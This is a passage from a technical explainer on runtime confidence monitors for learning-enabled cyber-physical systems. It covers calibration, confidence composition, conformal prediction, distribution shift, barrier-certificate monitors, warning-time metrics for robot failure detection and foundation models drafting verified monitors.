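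- The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (100·0.1 + 300·0.05)/400 = 0.0625.
- The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in either direction, here 0.1.
- The conservative calibration error is the largest overestimate, here also 0.1. It is zero or negative if the monitor never overestimates.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) introduced the last measure because missed alarms, unlike false ones, are unsafe.

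A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. If an assumption holds 80% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the assumption holds receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen case where it fails. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

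Engineers can correct a badly calibrated monitor without changing how it works. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each output by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to recorded cases. Halving the log-odds, for example, changes an output of 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The fitting procedure can also penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which makes the monitor more cautious.

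### Combining confidences

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions. Confidence composition, the method of Ruchkin and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write the condition for safety as a logical formula over them, such as A₁ ∧ A₂.
2. Build a confidence monitor for each assumption and calibrate it.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

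In the first step, engineers often divide the initial states and unknown parameters into small boxes and run a verification tool on each one. The assumption is then that the real system's initial state and parameters lie in one of the boxes for which the tool found a proof.

Suppose A₁ is the assumption that the camera's error is within its bound, and A₂ is the assumption that the brakes deliver at least the modelled deceleration. The monitors output accurate probabilities of 0.95 for A₁ and 0.90 for A₂. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95·0.90 = 0.855. Without independence, it is still at least 0.85, because the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. It is at most 0.90, because both can hold only when A₂ holds.

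If the two monitors output 0.90 and 0.95, the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.90. A weighted average would be between 0.90 and 0.95, so it overstates the confidence even in the best case. With outputs of 0.99 and 0.10, the average could be above 0.5, although the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.10.

Independence matters much more for redundant parts. If the car has two cameras and needs only one good reading, the formula is A₁ ∨ A₂, and the same two confidences give 1 − 0.05·0.10 = 0.995. But fog may blind both cameras, and then the true probability can be as low as 0.95, which makes the risk of both failing ten times as large. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that independence stops being a cautious assumption when failures share a cause. This is true of redundant sensors, but if both assumptions are necessary, a shared cause makes the product of their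 confidences too low.

The errors of the individual monitors also carry over to the product. For two assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the product's error, based on the monitors' maximum calibration errors and variances, under several independence conditions. The bound is loose in practice. In their first case study, the monitors' maximum errors were 0.157 and 0.322, which give a bound above 0.5, but the product's measured expected error was 0.087.

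The probability that the assumptions hold is a cautious estimate of the probability of safety, because the proof guarantees safety when they hold and a system can also stay safe by luck when they fail. If that happens in 18% of the cases where they fail, a confidence of 0.855 in the assumptions corresponds to a probability of safety of 0.855 + 0.145·0.18, or about 0.88. By a second theorem, a combined monitor overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold.

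### Two case studies

The first case study is the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car is considered safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The verification assumes, first, that the starting position and sensor errors lie in the verified region and, second, that the car moves as the model predicts for the gentler of two slopes. The simulator chose the slope at random, so the second assumption was often false. The data came from 2,002 runs.

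The second system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The first assumption concerns the vehicle's position and heading, and the second is again that it moves as modelled. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs, which limited how fast the vehicle could turn. For both systems, a statistical filter estimated the probability that the first assumption held, and a tool that compares recent measurements with the model estimated the probability for the second.

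The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into halves for calibration and testing.

| Monitor | Car: expected error | Car: largest overestimate | Car: AUC | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: largest overestimate | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
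| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The product beat both of its components in every column. Logistic regression's largest overestimate was smaller than the product's in both studies, but logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate require recordings in which both monitors ran together. With the product, separate teams can build and calibrate their monitors independently.

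The remaining errors are large for a safety decision. An overestimate of 0.18 means that in some bin, a confidence of 0.9 might correspond to a true probability of 0.72. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised the product's expected error from 0.11 to 0.31, so the monitor would have caused many unnecessary interventions. For the mountain car, the heavier penalty barely helped because the most confident predictions became even more overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warnings rather than for final decisions about safety.

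### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from a network's training data. A simple detector for images converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content and computes the distance to the nearest training images. It raises an alarm when this distance is larger than it is for almost all ordinary images.

This alarm means something different from a model monitor's alarm. If an exact model monitor rejects a step and the measurements are right, the monitored cycle of the verified model could not have produced that step. An unfamiliar image, however, does not contradict any premise of the proof. Even if a stop sign covered in stickers looks like nothing in the training data, the network may still read it correctly. Ruchkin and colleagues use a similar example to point out that nobody can say how far such an image invalidates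 a guarantee against collisions.

The opposite error is more dangerous. The network may miss a pedestrian in ordinary clothes on an ordinary street even if she resembles thousands of training images, and the detector then raises no alarm because the input is familiar.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network misreads 10 of them and 19 of the 950 familiar ones. A detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar images raises 40 alarms over images the network has read correctly and misses 19 of the 29 errors. Its output is still useful as evidence, because the probability of a correct reading is 80% after an alarm and 98% without one. A confidence monitor can use these two probabilities, whereas a rule that stops the car at every alarm would usually stop it when the network had read the image correctly.

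### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method behind the error margins for learned plant models, computes a bound on the camera's error for the proof to use, rather than estimating whether the error is within a bound the proof already uses.

The method needs K calibration scores, each of which measures how wrong a prediction was. For a camera, a score might be the error of an estimated distance in metres. With δ as the permitted probability of failure, the bound is the p-th smallest score, where

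p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and δ = 5%, p = 100·0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error was 0.4 metres, the next error will be at most 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof needs only that the new score and the calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 95 of these cases it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

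If p is larger than K, the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound therefore requires at least 19 scores for a failure probability of 5%, and at least 999 for 0.1%.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. For a particular set of 99 scores, the true coverage may well be 93% or 97%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their set gives at least 95% coverage can choose a higher rank. With 1,000 scores, one such correction selects the 990th smallest instead of the 951st.

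The average can also hide poor coverage in difficult conditions. If nine out of ten images are taken in daytime and the rest at night, a bound that covers 99% of the daytime errors and only 59% of the night-time errors still covers 95% overall. A car that drives only at night would get 59% coverage rather than the stated 95%.

### From one image to a whole drive

A safety proof needs the bound to hold throughout a drive, and errors in consecutive images are not independent. For a drive with 100 images, one solution is to allow each image a failure probability of 0.05%, so that the total is at most 5%. The rank formula then requires at least 1,999 recorded drives. Another solution is to treat each drive as one case and use its largest error as the score. Then 99 drives are enough, but one bad moment determines a drive's score, so the bound can be too wide for the rest of the drive.

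*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) makes the error bound depend on the system's state, because perception errors vary with the state. For example, camera images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner produces stray reflections at certain angles to a wall. A search algorithm divides the states into regions, each with its own error bound, and keeps the chance of exceeding any of these bounds during a run below a chosen limit. If a reachability tool then proves safety under these bounds, and the plant model is correct, a run of the analysed length is safe with a probability of at least one minus that limit.

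When bounds differ between regions, a set of reachable states may overlap several regions, and the tool has to follow each case separately. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases, which loses some precision but keeps the analysis manageable. They tested the method on a mountain car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that depend on time instead of state.

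### When operation differs from calibration

The main objection to these guarantees is that operating conditions stop resembling calibration conditions just when the monitor matters most. If engineers calibrate a camera in dry weather and the car then drives into snow, the error bound stays at 0.4 metres however large the errors become, because the calculation includes no data from snow.

One way to handle distribution shift is to allow for a limited amount of it in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for monitors that predict whether a system will meet a timed requirement, such as keeping a gap of 10 metres for the next five seconds. If the distance between the calibration and operating distributions is at most ε, a suitably enlarged bound keeps its full coverage. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification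 under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time.

If ε is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change, the engineers add ε to the target coverage when they calibrate. To keep 95% coverage when ε = 3%, they calibrate for 98%. With 99 scores, they choose the 98th smallest instead of the 95th. If ε is 5% or more, they would have to calibrate for at least 100%, and no finite bound achieves that without further knowledge of the errors.

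This reply works for small changes, such as a slightly worn lens, but not for the first snowfall, because snowy and dry images have so little in common that ε is close to 1. The camera's errors may have changed much less than the images, since a good network estimates distance correctly from many snowy images. But to measure that difference, the engineers need snowy drives with known distances, and with those they can calibrate again.

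Another option is to let the monitor keep learning during operation. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this on monitors that predict whether a robot will fail at its task. The robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the adaptive monitor raised false alarms in 8.2 to 8.9% of successful runs across the test suites, compared with 8.2 to 23.2% for a monitor with a fixed threshold band. In the first 20 runs after a change of conditions, the adaptive monitor's rate was still only 10 to 12%.

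Under the study's "compound drift" condition, where failures also became frequent, the rate rose to between 19 and 37%. Learning during operation therefore helped much less with severe changes than with moderate ones. The study also included tests on a real robot, but with only five calibration runs, and the rank formula requires at least nine for a 10% threshold.

### A test that needs no calibration set

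A monitor can do without calibration data if it tests a claim precise enough for observations to contradict. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, a system that starts in state x₀ stays safe with a probability of at least 1 − B(x₀). A learned B may not meet the third condition.

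The monitor treats this condition as a bet. It starts with a stake of M = 1 and after each step multiplies the stake by

1 + λ·(B(new state) − B(old state))

The monitor chooses λ ≥ 0 before it sees the new state. If B does not increase on average, the bet has no expected profit, whatever rule chooses λ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

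The simplest rule sets λ to 1/B(old state), which makes the stake equal to the current value of B divided by its first value. The alarm comes at B = 0.4 if B starts at 0.02, but not until B = 2 if it starts at 0.1, when the system may already be unsafe. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt λ to recent changes, so that the monitor bets more when B has been rising and nothing when it has been falling.

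The experiments included 1,000 runs of each simulated system from each of 1,000 starting states. When the certificate was valid, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9%, below the permitted 5%. On two systems with invalid certificates, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% and 79% of the starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the simple rule.

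An alarm does not mean an accident is near. In one of the systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of the runs raised an alarm, although no run left the safe region. The test also assumes the monitor can measure the state, so it would not detect a camera whose errors hide the increase in B.

### How much warning the monitors give

Cao and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm with a vision-language-action model. They introduced faults that rotated the arm's movement commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs (46.11%). When alarms triggered a stop and locked the arm's brakes, it did so in 19 (10.56%). The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

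In one run, the alarm came at step 154, and without the stop the arm would have left the workspace at step 206. In most of the failures that the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. To get earlier alarms, the researchers had lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 22.22% of the runs were unsafe. Stopping was also an easy fallback here because an arm with locked brakes is safe, unlike an aircraft with stopped engines.

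Other studies measure warning time from the moment at which a failure begins. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *ReAP* (2026) use the same formula:

Δt = average of (start of failure − time of alarm)/(length of run)

A positive value means the alarm came before the failure began. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, an established monitor had a negative value in three of four settings. The worst was −0.272, so in a run of 300 steps the alarm would come about 82 steps after the failure began. A language model annotated the failure start times, which adds some uncertainty.

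The average warning time excludes failures the monitor missed, so a monitor can score well by detecting only a few obvious failures early. In *ReAP*, the monitor with the largest average warning time on one robot model detected few of the failures. On another model, the monitors that warned earliest raised substantially more false alarms. Warning time is therefore not very informative without the detection and false alarm rates.

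*Streaming Failure Forecasting* counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest time in which the robot has ever completed the task. On one test suite, the adaptive monitor raised early alarms in 48% of the failing runs, compared with 39% for a version that stopped learning. An alarm that is early by this definition may still come too late for the robot to recover.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how much effort a false one wastes. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the false alarm rate at which stopping a robot saves as much effort as it wastes. The tested monitor detected 87.9% of the failures with one robot model and 51.9% with another, on average after about 130 steps. The engineers had set it to a false alarm rate of 5%, but on new runs it reached 7.25% and 7.04%. The break-even rates were 1.01% and 0.45%. False alarms wasted a lot of effort because they came after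 about 62 steps and ended runs that would have succeeded.

These break-even rates apply to robots that merely lose time when they fail. If a failure can injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms is acceptable.

Counting false alarms becomes harder once a monitor can intervene. If a robot arm's brakes stop it and no accident follows, the alarm may have been false or the stop may have prevented an accident. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, likewise notes that a successful intervention does not make the alarm before it false. Researchers can separate the two cases in simulation by repeating the run without the intervention, as Cao and colleagues did, but they cannot exactly repeat a drive on a real road.

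### Foundation models that write monitors

Experts still have to write the assumptions and the monitors, which takes a lot of work for a large system. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposed giving part of this work to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested.

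In the proposed workflow, a foundation model translates a requirement into a candidate monitor. An independent tool, such as a theorem prover, then checks the candidate against the property it should test. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample and the model tries again. Engineers do not have to trust the model, because only the checker can accept a monitor.

Suppose a foundation model writes the water tank's model monitor but omits the condition that the new level must not be negative. Such a check can catch this error. The prover could return a step from 0.2 litres to −0.8 litres after one second of draining at one litre per second. The candidate monitor accepts this step, but no run of the verified model produces it.

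Engineers also have to test candidates on recordings of normal operation, because a correctness check does not catch every mistake. If the foundation model repeated the earlier mistake of adding t⁺ = 0, the candidate would pass the prover's check because it would still accept only steps that fit the system model, but it would raise constant false alarms on the recordings.

Some properties cannot be turned into monitors because they depend on hidden quantities or future events, or take too long to evaluate. Others need a numerical threshold that a proof does not provide, such as the confidence below which a car should brake. The agenda recommends choosing these thresholds by testing near known failures, and keeping this empirical evidence separate from formal guarantees.

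It also warns against collapsing proofs, test results and statistical estimates into a single confidence score. Ruchkin, a co-author, had earlier developed a method that produces such a score for the assumptions of a proof. The two positions are compatible if the system also keeps the individual numbers. A fallback controller needs them because it cannot tell from a combined confidence of 0.855 whether to distrust the camera or the brakes. If the camera is in doubt, the car can slow down and keep a larger distance, but if the brakes are in doubt, it has to start slowing down much earlier.

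No checker can establish that a formal requirement expresses what people meant. "Keep a safe distance" becomes precise only when someone specifies the road, the weather and the behaviour of the other drivers. If a foundation model leaves wet roads out of the requirement, the prover will still correctly confirm that the monitor matches it.
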